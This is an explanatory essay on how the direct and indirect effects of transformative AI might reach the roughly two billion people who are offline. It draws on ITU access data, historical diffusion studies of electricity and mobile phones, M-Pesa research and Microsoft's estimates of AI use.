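# How quickly would advanced AI's effects reach people outside the digital economy?

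## Who is offline, and what it would mean for AI to reach them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most writing about its effects concerns people who would work with such systems or lose work to them, such as programmers, lawyers, clerks and call-centre staff. But about two billion people do not use the internet, and many more earn and spend mostly without digital tools. Most of the evidence on how soon they would feel any effect comes from the history of earlier technologies.

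Economists often class AI with steam power, electricity and computing as a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across most of the economy. *Cutting Through the Noise*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, explains that such technologies also keep improving and lead to further inventions. But they do not automatically help the people they reach. The post describes a randomized trial in rural Kenya that compared households newly connected to the electricity grid with unconnected households. After 16 months, and again after 32, the connected families were no better off and their children had learned no more. Some could afford a light bulb but not an appliance to earn a living with. The things a technology needs in order to be useful are called its complements. Electricity needs appliances, and an AI assistant needs a device, a signal, some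 schooling and often the money to act on its advice.

A trial of this kind compares connected households with their neighbours, so it cannot detect anything electricity does for both, such as cheaper soap from a factory that runs on it or vaccines that a clinic can keep cold. A direct effect reaches a person who uses the technology, while an indirect effect reaches a person who does not, through prices, jobs, public services, government or war.

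The distinction between direct and indirect effects comes from research on farming. In *World Poverty and the Role of Agricultural Technology*, de Janvry and Sadoulet (2002) separated the gains of farmers who adopt a new technology from the gains that others get through cheaper food, new jobs and wider growth. Their definition covers only gains, but losses have to count too, since a farmer who keeps the old seed may get less for his grain once his neighbours' harvests grow. Whether an effect is direct depends on who uses the technology, not on how large the effect is. If a nurse checks a diagnosis with an AI system, the effect on the nurse is direct and the effect on the patient is indirect, even if it saves the patient's life.

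### Two billion people

The standard count of internet users comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Its *Facts and Figures 2026* (ITU, 2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not. Rural people are less likely to be online than urban people (63% against 82%), and women less likely than men (74% against 79%), but the differences between rich and poor countries are far larger.

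| ITU estimates for 2026 | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly data per mobile broadband subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

Lack of a signal explains only a small part of why people are offline. ITU estimates that 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, which is enough for basic internet use. The remaining 3% is about 250 million people, so at least 1.7 billion of the 2 billion people offline could in principle connect where they live. The most common reason they don't is the price of a phone. Coverage is worse in the rural areas of low-income countries, where nearly 30% of people had no way to connect, according to ITU's *Facts and Figures 2024* (2024).

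The data are only precise enough to say that about two billion people are offline. Few countries can afford regular household surveys of internet use, and results can take two years or more to appear, so ITU (2025) fills the gaps with statistical models based on subscriptions, prices and national income. ITU also revises its estimates for earlier years as data arrive. *Global Internet use continues to rise but disparities remain* (ITU, 2024) put 5.5 billion people online in 2024, but ITU (2025) raised that year's figure to 5.8 billion. This revision of 300 million was larger than the growth of about 240 million that ITU then reported for 2025. ITU has since lowered its estimate of the number of people offline in 2025 from 2.2 billion to 2.1 billion. Because of these revisions, subtracting one edition's headline figure from the next gives the wrong pace of change.

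### No phone, no internet, no digital income

People who are offline are in quite different situations from one another, and some people who are online live much as they would without the internet. The best source on the details is a 2024 World Bank survey, reported in *The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It counts adults as internet users if they went online at least once in the previous three months, which is a low bar.

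People without a phone live disproportionately in South Asia, where 32% of adults own none, and in sub-Saharan Africa, where 25% own none. They tend to be poor, and a large share are women. In South Asia, 46% of women have no phone, compared with 19% of men, and more than 300 million women without one live in five countries: Bangladesh, Egypt, Ethiopia, India and Pakistan. Among adults without a phone, 69% in South Asia and 77% in sub-Saharan Africa said they could not afford the device. About half of them in South Asia and a third in sub-Saharan Africa use someone else's phone, so a message can often reach them, though perhaps late and through a husband or neighbour.

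Another group has phones but does not use the internet. Across Africa, 66% of people own a mobile phone and 36% are online, according to ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025). The difference is only a rough estimate of the group's size, because ITU measures phone ownership among people aged 10 and over and because some people go online with someone else's phone. People in this group typically have a basic phone, which makes calls, sends texts and, in many countries, transfers money through short menus that need no internet connection. Its long battery life is useful where the power often fails. Klapper and colleagues found that only 20% of adults with a basic phone use the internet, compared with 92% of those with a smartphone. Basic phones outnumber smartphones in 18 of the countries they surveyed, 17 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Basic phone owners may also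 struggle with text, because the keypad may offer only Latin letters and many people, especially South Asian women, cannot read their own language in that script. Still, relatives can send them money and health workers can call them, neither of which was easy a generation ago.

The hardest people to count are those who are online but whose income does not depend on it, such as a farmer who swaps voice messages with cousins but sells tomatoes for cash. In low- and middle-income countries, 67% of adults use the internet and 45% use social media, but only 6% told World Bank interviewers that they used apps or websites to earn money. Some of the other 61% of adults who are online may still have a stake in the digital economy, since a bank clerk, a factory worker whose employer sells online, or a trader who finds buyers through a chat group might well answer no to that question. The 6% better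 indicates how rarely people in these countries work directly through the internet. Many of the 61%, along with nearly everyone offline, still earn and spend mostly without digital tools, which is what being outside the digital economy means here.

### What a farming household buys

Subsistence farmers are seldom isolated from the wider economy. A family might grow maize on a hectare of land, eat most of it and own no phone. If the family uses fertilizer, it probably buys some made from natural gas, at a price that moves with the price of gas. The cooking oil may be palm oil from Indonesia or Malaysia. A son who works on building sites in the capital sends money home before the school term starts. When a child has a fever, the clinic provides a test and tablets designed and manufactured on other continents, and a foreign donor may have paid for them.

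A change in AI use elsewhere could affect the family through any of those links, even if they own no device. If AI-run companies bid up the price of gas for their power stations, fertilizer could cost more. If AI speeds up drug development, the clinic may one day have better medicines. The son's wages depend on who is building in the capital and with what money.

The strength of these links varies a great deal. Many African farmers buy little or no fertilizer, and bad roads and border taxes partly separate village prices from world prices. Klapper and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of adults in low- and middle-income countries receive money from abroad, so for most families a relative who helps out is likely to work in the same country. Medical costs, however, are among people's most common financial worries, and poorer adults are more likely than richer ones to borrow for them. A household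 that is nearly self-sufficient in food can still depend heavily on which treatments distant laboratories have invented.

### The insulation claim

The opposing view, the insulation claim, is that people outside the digital economy would feel little of transformative AI for decades. There is a good case for it. Today's AI is best at work done on a computer, and a country of farmers, market traders and motorcycle-taxi drivers has little of that to automate. Robots that could do physical work would have to compete with low wages. Suppose a robot costs $10,000 a year, before maintenance, and does the work of two people. If each earns $20,000, the robot saves its owner $30,000 a year, but if each earns $1,000, it loses the owner $8,000. Low-income countries also host only 0.2% of the world's data-centre capacity, and fewer than 5% of their phone towers offer 4G or 5G, against 40% in high-income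 countries, according to the World Bank's *Digital technology is driving the future of jobs*. In sub-Saharan Africa, an entry-level smartphone can cost 73% of a poor household's average monthly income. Each obstacle takes years to remove, and removing one isn't enough, since someone with a cheap phone still needs a signal and the ability to read the screen. Families that grow their own food could also keep feeding themselves even if AI disrupted office work elsewhere.

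If the claim is right, people whom AI cannot put out of work for thirty years may also wait that long for its benefits. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads ITU, is concerned with missed benefits when she says that "being offline means being shut out of countless opportunities".

All three main supports for the claim (the kind of work, the wages and the infrastructure) concern whether people and firms in poor countries would use AI themselves. They make a strong argument that direct effects would come slowly. But people would be insulated only if indirect effects were also slow or weak, and low wages and missing phone towers don't establish that. A war or a jump in the price of bread can affect a village that has no 4G. Indirect effects need not be fast or large, though. How fast and large they would be is an empirical question, and earlier technologies offer some guidance, because most of them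 also affected people who never bought or operated them.

Each of those cases can show how the effect reached people, how many years it took, and whether it helped or harmed them.

The path by which AI's effects reach people offline matters because each path depends on different things. Price changes reach them only if there are traders and a passable road, and vaccines only if a health worker turns up. An armed drone requires nothing from the people below it, so being poor doesn't protect them from it.

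Economists who study the spread of technology usually measure the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and the intensity of use, which is how much the country then uses it relative to rich countries. Both measures describe users. For people who never use the technology, the relevant lag is the time from its first regular use anywhere to the first clear change in their own income, prices, health or safety. This lag can differ widely from the adoption lag, and it can be shorter. For example, a new product made in one country can ruin growers in another well before anyone there buys it.

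The same effect often helps some people and harms others, even within one village. A fall in the price of grain helps families who buy more than they sell and hurts net sellers. Labourers may pay less for grain but then lose days of work on the bigger farms. The average effect can be near zero while some people go hungry, so it matters who gained, who lost, and whether those who lost had other means of support.

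## Two centuries of technology diffusion

The insulation claim rests partly on how long people in poor countries would take to start using AI, and economists have good records of how long earlier technologies took. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread sooner than older ones. But the adoption date shows little about how widely a technology is used. A country counts as having adopted the telephone whether it has one exchange in its capital or a line in every house. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) therefore measures both the adoption lag and the intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries, from a cotton-spinning machine of 1779 to the internet.

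### One curve, shifted two ways

When the number of telephone lines in a country, relative to the size of its economy, is plotted year by year, the curve climbs steeply after the telephone arrives and then flattens. Other countries' curves have nearly the same shape but are shifted horizontally or vertically. The horizontal shift gives the adoption lag, so a country that got the telephone 30 years later has a curve 30 years further to the right. The vertical shift gives the intensity of use, since the curve stays lower, even after it flattens, in a country that uses the telephone less.

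Nobody could read these shifts off a chart by eye, because richer countries buy more of everything and most technologies keep improving. Comin and Mestieri fit an equation that allows for both. With the values they chose for two of its constants, it has roughly this form:

*log(use) = log(national income) + decade trend + technology trend + country's level + b × [0.3 × log(years since arrival) − 0.7 × log(income per person)]*

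"Use" means either a technology's output, such as tonnes of steel, or the number of machines, such as computers. The final term accounts for the higher wages in rich countries, which make anything that needs labour more expensive.

The method estimates the adoption lag from the bend in the curve. The logarithm of the years since arrival rises by 0.69 between the first year and the second, but by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and the fifty-first. So if a country's use of a technology is growing fast but the growth is slowing sharply, the technology must have arrived recently, and the rate of slowing indicates when. The method can date an arrival that nobody recorded, provided the data include some of the bend.

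Comin and Mestieri calculate a country's intensity of use from its level, the constant that raises or lowers the whole curve. They adjust the level for late arrival and express it relative to the average of 17 rich "Western" countries, including Japan. The resulting index shows how far use falls short of what the country's income would predict, so the shortfall comes on top of whatever people go without because they are poor. In the model, a 1% drop in the index also goes with a drop of more than 1% in use. An intensity of 50% therefore doesn't mean half as many telephones per person.

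Comin and Mestieri fit the curves in two steps. They first use data from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest and most reliable records, to estimate how fast each technology improves and how sharply its curve bends. They then hold those estimates fixed and find the arrival date and level that best fit the data for each of the other countries.

This gave them estimates for 1,841 country-technology pairs, of which they kept 1,189 (65%). They dropped an estimate if it put a technology's arrival too long before its invention (more than 20 years for a technology invented in 1800, or 5 years for one invented in 2000), or if the lag was too imprecise to distinguish statistically from zero. Most of the implausible dates came from countries whose records begin after the bend, when the curve is nearly straight and almost any arrival date fits. The estimates they kept are still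 rough. A tenth of those for the postal service put its arrival at least five years before its invention.

| Technology | Invented | Countries with a usable estimate | Mean adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-spinning spindles | 1779 | 23 | 130 years |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 40 | 110 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 75 | 47 years |
| Tractors | 1892 | 87 | 57 years |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 71 | 14 years |
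| Internet | 1983 | 42 | 6 years |

The average lag across all 25 technologies is 42 years, but lags vary widely between countries. Electricity took 16 years or less to reach the quickest tenth of countries and 71 years or more to reach the slowest tenth. The lags also depend on the starting year chosen for each technology. Comin and Mestieri date the internet from 1983, which gives an average lag of 6 years. The average would be 20 years if they dated it from 1969, when American researchers linked the first computers of its forerunner, the Arpanet.

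### Quicker arrival, thinner use

Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags have shortened everywhere, but faster outside the West. For a technology invented in 1820, their fitted lines give a lag of 37 years in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the lags are 11 and 14 years, so the gap has shrunk from 42 years to about 3.

Meanwhile, the gap in how intensively countries use new technologies has widened. According to the fitted line, countries outside the West used technologies invented in 1820 at about 55% of the Western level. That figure falls by half a percent for each later year of invention, reaching 24% for technologies invented in 1983. New technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but people there use them much less, even after allowing for income.

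These trends may explain much of the modern income gap between rich and poor countries. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri put the increase at a factor of 3.9. To estimate how much of that increase technology could explain, they simulated two economies with access to the same inventions. The economies differ only in their adoption lags and intensity of use, which follow the estimated trends. In 1765, the pace of invention jumps from a rate that supports 0.2% annual growth to one that supports 2%. By 2000, the simulated gap has widened by a factor of 2.95, about 75% of the actual 3.9. Comin's *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* reports 80%, based on an earlier version of the estimates.

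Adoption lags and differences in how intensively technology was used each produced about half of the widening in the income gap in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, shorter lags narrowed the gap, but less intensive use widened it by more. If intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the simulated income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

This accounting result doesn't identify a cause. The intensity figure reflects anything that makes a country use less of a technology than its income would predict, such as missing roads, scarce credit, taxes or lobbying by industries the technology threatens. Comin and Mestieri checked whether newer technologies need more capital or are more often general-purpose, and found no sign of either. Geography hasn't changed, and Comin argues that political institutions have become more alike across countries over the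 past century, so neither can easily explain a growing gap.

Comin conjectures that countries that industrialised early had a head start in using every later invention because they had already built up know-how. In his account, a firm usually finds a use for a new machine because it has worked with the one before, and workers learn on the job from people who already have the skills. For the same reason, he considers leapfrogging, in which a poor country skips a stage of technology, "over-hyped". The mobile phone is the usual counterexample, but he replies that rich countries found even more uses for it. His explanation is plausible but largely untested.

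If AI followed this pattern, it would arrive early in poor countries, but few people there would use it much. The early arrival would weaken the insulation claim, while the low use would support it by keeping direct effects small.

### A technology invented in 2022

The fitted lines make it possible to work out what the pattern would predict for a technology invented in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. That is 202 years after 1820, the year from which Comin and Mestieri count. For countries outside the West:

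*Adoption lag = exp(4.37 − 0.0106 × 202) = exp(2.23), or about 9 years*

*Intensity of use = exp(−0.60 − 0.0050 × 202) = exp(−1.61), or about 20% of the Western level*

Here exp undoes the logarithm. The same calculation for Western countries gives a lag of about 8 years, so the technology would arrive almost simultaneously everywhere, in around 2030, but non-Western countries would then use it only a fifth as intensively as Western ones. The paper gives two slightly different slopes for the lag, 0.0106 in its table and 1.106% a year in its text. The second gives 8.5 years, so the difference hardly matters.

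The prediction for the lag has already failed. ChatGPT's users needed only a device that was already online. Little more than three years after its release, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported that more than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with fewer than one in ten in many poorer countries. Those rates do not confirm the 20% intensity, despite appearing to match it, because they are raw shares of users, unadjusted for income, from the first years of a technology that is still spreading.

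The method overestimates the lag even for the internet. The fitted line gives a lag of 14 years outside the West, but the internet arrived within 9 years in nine out of ten countries with a usable estimate, Western or not. A straight line through two centuries of data evidently doesn't capture how fast a technology can spread over networks that already exist.

The intensity figure is even less reliable. Invention dates explain only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West, and the estimates for individual technologies don't fall steadily. Averaged across all countries, intensity was lowest for machines of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries: 24% for harvesters, 27% for cars and 30% for tractors. The much newer cellphones and internet have intensities of 48% and 47%. These averages are not strictly comparable, because the mix of countries differs from one technology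 to another, but they don't suggest that the next technology must have a lower intensity than the last. Comin and Mestieri also consider whether intensity dropped once, around 1860, instead of declining continuously. They find that a continuous decline fits better, though neither version fits well. Their simulation holds both the lag and the intensity constant after 1983. On that assumption, the intensity for 2022 would be 24%, not 20%.

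The contrast between the two numbers is the safest conclusion to draw from the exercise. Two centuries of data give good reason to expect short adoption lags and some reason to expect light use. Trends fitted to past technologies such as tractors and telephones cannot establish whether far more capable AI could overcome the obstacles to heavier use.

### Doubts about the study

Comin and Mestieri infer adoption lags from the shape of a curve rather than observing them directly, so if the curve is wrong, the lags are wrong too. As their main check, they let the curve's bend differ from country to country. In 94% of cases they could not reject the hypothesis that the bend was the same as in the baseline countries, and both trends still held. The check is less demanding than it sounds, because short or noisy series would rarely let them reject that hypothesis. It is more reassuring that the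 curves account for about 65% of the variation that remains once the broad trends are removed.

The treatment of income matters more for the 75% figure. The basic equation assumes that when a country becomes 1% richer, its demand for a technology rises by 1%. Comin and Mestieri estimated this response from American, British and French records at between about 1.6% and 2%. If that is right, some of what is counted as weak use in the basic equation is the result of low income. With the higher response, technology accounts for 67% of the widening in incomes instead of 75%.

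*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in roughly 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. This is harder to reconcile with the divergence, but both findings can hold if each new technology opens a wider gap than the one before and the gap then begins to close. However, Comin and Mestieri assume that a country's intensity of use for a given technology never changes, so in their model a latecomer can catch up only by moving along the curve. Given the convergence within technologies, low use of AI in its first decade would be weak evidence of low use in its third.

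The choice of technologies is another weakness. Comin and Mestieri started from a database of 104 technologies and picked 25 that had good records in both rich and poor countries, including for the early years. Inventions that failed, or that never spread beyond a few rich countries, were unlikely to be included. The adoption lags also leave out countries that a technology never reached, and the internet figure comes from only 42 of the 139 countries. The average invention probably takes longer than 42 years to spread, if it spreads at all. This bias matters less for transformative AI than for inventions in general, because transformative AI would by definition be among the most important technologies in history.

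The "rest of the world" also combines countries with very different incomes. Comin and Mestieri split it into four income groups and found much the same trends, which partly addresses this problem. But every figure in the study describes a whole country, and a technology can be present in a country for a century without reaching most of its villages.

### Why power lines stop short of homes

Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. On average, it reached a country around 1929, 47 years after 1882. Yet 720 million people still had no electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures summarised in the Norwegian news report *Rekordmange fikk strøm i Afrika* (Øvrebø, 2026). About 600 million of them live in sub-Saharan Africa.

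The number of people without electricity depends on what counts as having it. For 2024, the World Bank (2026) and its partner agencies put the world total at 655 million, while the IEA's *Access to electricity stagnates, leaving globally 730 million in the dark* (2025) put it at 730 million. Part of the difference is probably that the IEA doesn't count a home as having electricity if its only supply is a solar lantern or a panel of up to 10 watts, though such a home may well be able to charge a phone.

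Øvrebø reports that the number of people without electricity in sub-Saharan Africa fell by 8 million in 2025, the largest drop since the IEA began counting in 2000. Kenya, Mozambique, Senegal and Uganda did especially well, and small solar systems and local mini-grids helped alongside the main grid. At that pace, the region would still need about 70 years to reach everyone.

Population growth is one reason for the slow progress. Between 2022 and 2024, sub-Saharan Africa connected about 42 million people a year while its population grew by about 38 million, according to allAfrica's *Sub-Saharan Africa Accounts for 86% of Global Electricity Access Gap* (2026). The number of rural people in the region without electricity rose from 376 million in 2010 to 447 million in 2024, according to the World Bank.

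Cost is the other main reason, and it can keep a house unconnected even when a power line runs past it. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019), which reports the Kenyan trial that found no gains for newly connected families, also measured what a connection cost and what people would pay for one. The trial covered 150 rural communities that already had a transformer, yet 94.5% of the households within 600 metres of it had no connection. The standard price was $398, and most rural Kenyans earned less than $1,000 a year.

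Lee and colleagues randomly assigned some communities to receive subsidised offers, which households had eight weeks to accept. When the connection was free, nearly everyone took it. At $171, take-up was only 23 percentage points higher than in communities that faced the full price, and at $284 it was 6 points higher. They estimated from these responses that the average household valued a connection at about $147.

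Connecting a home cost $1,226 on average. The cost per home falls as more neighbours join, because they share poles and wires, but it would still have been $739 if the whole community had signed up. At the standard price, the supplier therefore lost more than $800 on an average connection, and it would have lost more at a price most families would pay. It could not expect to recover the money through monthly bills, because newly connected households used very little power. In 2013 Kenya Power, the national utility, announced that it would stop making new rural connections except to homes a single cable away from an existing line. It resumed after the government agreed to cover its losses temporarily.

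The $147 figure may be too low. A family that valued electricity highly might not have been able to raise the money in eight weeks, especially without credit. Households also waited an average of seven months to be connected after paying, and frequent power cuts made the service less attractive. Cheaper credit and a more reliable grid would raise demand, but it would have to rise about fivefold to cover the cost, even at full coverage.

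Households that get electricity also tend to use little of it for years. The share of people in sub-Saharan Africa with access rose from around 30% in 2012 to 50% in 2024, but the IEA found that the average connected household's consumption fell by about a quarter. Tariffs rose faster than incomes in many countries, and new customers, many of them rural, still used much less than the regional average several years after they were connected. The pattern of a technology arriving quickly but being used little therefore appears within countries as well as between them.

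A 2026 post on the blog Under Development rejects the argument that a sufficiently useful technology will attract investment in whatever it lacks, for example that more companies and donors would pay for power lines if AI made electricity more valuable. The post points out that electricity has been useful for 140 years and hundreds of millions of Africans still have none. When people lack several complements at once, providing one of them achieves little, so nobody has much reason to pay for it. This objection is strong for grids and the appliances that run on them, but weaker for phones, which need so little power that a small solar panel is enough.

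A village can also have electricity before its households do. Kenya's Rural Electrification Authority connected public buildings first, and by June 2014 it reported power in 89% of the country's 23,167 identified market centres, secondary schools and health clinics. At that time only 32% of households nationwide had electricity. The share was far lower in rural areas, where most families still lit their homes with kerosene.

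## Mobile phones, AI assistants and the 2026 memory shortage

Mobile phones have spread through poor countries much faster than electricity. About half of people in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity, but three quarters of adults there own a phone, and owners without power at home often pay a kiosk to charge their phones. In much of the region, fewer than one adult in fifty had a landline, according to Under Development, yet mobile networks reached roughly half of adults within two decades. If AI could reach people through the phones they already own, its direct effects might not take decades.

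### Why phones spread where landlines had not

A landline, like a grid connection, needs a wire to every home. The company pays for the wire up front and hopes to recover the money through monthly bills, which is risky when the customer has an irregular income and no formal address. In many African countries the company was also a state monopoly with a long waiting list. A mobile tower covers everyone within several kilometres, and customers provide their own handsets, so adding a customer costs the operator almost nothing.

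With prepaid airtime, customers buy credit in small amounts from a kiosk before they call, so the operator has no unpaid bills to collect, and a family can spend nothing in a bad month without losing its number. In most poor countries the caller also pays for the whole call, so a phone with no credit can still receive one. People soon learned to ring once and hang up to ask a better-off relative to call back.

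Sharing a phone spread its cost across many users. In Bangladesh, from 1997, the Grameen group lent village women the money for a phone, and the women sold calls to their neighbours by the minute. Private companies built most of the towers. Governments licensed several competing operators in the 1990s and 2000s, and the operators built quickly because even very poor people would pay for calls. They ran the towers on diesel where there was no grid.

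An AI service that works over these networks needs no new towers or wires. What it requires of the user depends on whether it runs on a smartphone or over an ordinary call.

### What M-Pesa did for poor households

The best evidence that a basic phone can change poor people's incomes comes from M-Pesa, a money-transfer service that the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched in 2007. A customer gives cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits it to the customer's phone. The customer can then send the money using a short menu on the phone, and the recipient collects cash from another agent.

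Better-off households signed up for M-Pesa first, so comparing users with non-users would exaggerate its benefits. In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, Suri and Jack (2016) instead compared households by how much the number of agents within a kilometre of home rose between 2008 and 2010. They surveyed about 3,000 households in 2008 and followed them until 2014. Households that gained more nearby agents later spent more per person. From that difference, Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of Kenya's total, out of poverty, and that 185,000 women had moved from farming into business as their main occupation. The gains were larger in households headed by women.

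The figure of 194,000 is scaled up from a statistical estimate, not a count of households. It is right only if agents did not tend to open where incomes were about to grow anyway. Suri and Jack found little evidence that the early spread of agents was related to households' earlier circumstances, but that check can't fully rule out the problem. Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is Fin-tech the New Panacea for Poverty Alleviation and Local Development?*, objected that the study neglects small businesses that fail and debts people run up through their phones.

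The evidence for how M-Pesa helped households is stronger than the evidence for its total effect. In an earlier study, *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (2014), Suri and Jack examined how households coped with shocks such as illness or a failed harvest. Households without M-Pesa cut their consumption by 7%, while those with it did not have to, because more relatives and friends sent them money.

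The 2016 study compares households by how close they were to agents rather than by whether they had an account, so its estimate includes any effect on neighbours who never signed up. The study also shows that M-Pesa needed few complements. Most users already had a phone and relatives with money to send. They lacked a nearby shop that would swap cash for phone credit, and Safaricom could create one by paying the shopkeeper a commission.

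### Who uses AI now

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI, according to Microsoft figures that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The earlier figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The Global North here means rich industrial countries, and the Global South means all other countries, including China.

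| Share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |

Microsoft describes the gap in usage between North and South as widening, from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. But the number of users per hundred people grew at a similar rate in both, by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the South's rate has stayed at a little over half of the North's.

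That gap is much smaller than two centuries of technology diffusion would suggest, but in a count of users, someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who works with AI all day. Deena Mousa, who writes Under Development, cites data from the AI company Anthropic showing that use of its assistant, Claude, is 4.6 times what would be expected from population in Singapore and 0.27 times in India. Use per person is therefore about 17 times higher in Singapore. By Microsoft's 2025 estimates, the share of people who use any AI tool was only about four times higher in Singapore than in India. The comparison is rough because Claude is one product and is popular with programmers, but it fits the older pattern of technologies arriving early and being used lightly.

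### How Microsoft estimates AI use

*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft infers most of this use from telemetry, the anonymised records that Windows computers send back unless their owners opt out. The records show how many people visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Microsoft excludes people who used the computer for less than 90 minutes in a month. Where unusually few people share their records, it blends the estimate with the global average.

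Extending the estimate from Windows users to a whole population is harder. Misra and colleagues multiply the share of Windows users who use AI by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet. They then scale up the result to include phones, using each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, and subtract an allowance for people who use both.

Suppose that 40% of a country's Windows users visit AI sites, that 10% of working-age people have a computer, and that mobile traffic is one and a half times desktop traffic. That gives 4% of people using AI on a computer and 6% on a phone, or just under 10% after accounting for overlap. But the 10% for computers may be an assumption, because Misra and colleagues rescale computer ownership so that the country with the fewest computers per person gets a value of 0.1, to avoid estimates they consider unrealistically low. If only 3%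 of people there had a computer, the same calculation would give about 3% using AI, not 10%. The estimate could also be too low, since many people in poor countries own a phone but have never had a computer. For the poorest countries, then, the figures show little more than that use is low.

A survey can give a very different estimate of AI use. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, contrasts a survey in which 97.5% of online adults in Kenya had used an AI tool in the past month with another report's figure of 8.7%. Part of the gap arises because the survey left out everyone offline. But about 36% of Kenyans are online, by the figures that Misra and colleagues use, so the survey would still imply that about 35% of the population uses AI, four times the lower figure. The rest of the gap probably comes from who answers online surveys and from counting people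 who used AI only once in the month.

### People who are already online

*Measuring AI Diffusion* finds that AI use in poorly connected countries looks much higher when only people with internet access are counted. In Zambia, 12% of working-age people used AI in the 2025 data, but 34% of those with internet access did. In Pakistan, the figures were 10% and 33%. In the 15 least-connected countries for which Misra and colleagues had national data, AI use averaged 9%, compared with 17% across the full set of 111 countries. Among people with internet access, it averaged 23% in those 15 countries, slightly above the 20% in the others.

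Misra and colleagues conclude that demand already exists and that the main obstacle is access. They are probably right about the people now online, but they overstate how many of them use AI. They divide the share of working-age people who use AI by the share of the whole population that uses the internet. In a country as young as Zambia, many of those offline are small children, so the share of working-age people online must be higher than the national figure. If it were 45% instead of 35%, the estimated share of internet users who use AI would fall from 34% to about 27%.

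A few of the most striking figures are of little use. The paper's appendix lists AI use at 55% of internet users in Burundi, but Microsoft had too little data on Burundi to make a national estimate. The 55% comes from dividing the average rate of AI use across eight East African countries by Burundi's own very low rate of internet use.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to people who are still offline. The Zambians now online are likely to be richer, more urban and better educated than the rest, and Misra and colleagues acknowledge that later arrivals may take up AI more slowly. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) classified 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free chatbot between April and September 2024. Schoolwork was the most common use in two thirds of countries, and it made up a larger share of use in poorer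 countries. Leisure was more common in rich countries. This suggests that the typical early user in poor countries was a student, and that relatively few were farmers or market traders.

### Languages with little text online

Many of those students were writing in English. Daepp and Slaughter found that English was heavily over-represented in Asian and African countries, especially where the chatbots of 2024 handled local languages badly. Someone who spoke only Chichewa, one of the main languages of Malawi, could not switch to English.

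Language models learn from text, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have very little of it online. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much this holds back AI use. In countries where the main language has little online text, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, against 21.3% elsewhere. Most of that gap reflects income, electricity, internet access and age. After adjusting for these, the paper estimates that use was still 2.1 percentage points, or about a fifth, lower than it would otherwise have been.

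The shortfall could be anywhere from 4% to 38%, and the weighting leaves the equivalent of only about 21 comparison countries. The estimate also assigns each country a single main language. Chad, Benin and the Democratic Republic of Congo all count as well served, presumably because French is an official language, although many of their villagers don't speak it. The language barrier for people outside the digital economy is therefore probably higher than the national figures suggest.

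For some languages the barrier is falling quickly. On a standard exam-style test, a 2023 model from OpenAI answered 70% of questions correctly in English and 50% in Japanese, and its 2024 successor scored 89% and 80%, according to Microsoft. AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released a model with much better Korean. The timing suggests that people take up AI when it works in their own language, though other things also changed in those months. But models can learn Japanese and Korean from vast amounts of text. Misra and Zamir's team see no way to bring the least documented languages up to the same standard without collecting new data, and they found no sign that the gap in use was closing between 2024 and 2025.

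### AI over an ordinary phone call

Most AI assistants require a smartphone, a data connection and the ability to read, but a voice service reached by an ordinary phone call requires none of these. The caller dials a number and asks a question, software in a data centre turns the speech into text, a model writes an answer, and a synthetic voice reads it out. In December 2024 OpenAI opened such a number to callers in the United States, who could use it from any telephone. Text messages are cheaper than calls, but users must be able to read them. Either service would make AI available to most people who own a basic phone, if it understood their language and somebody paid for the calls or messages.

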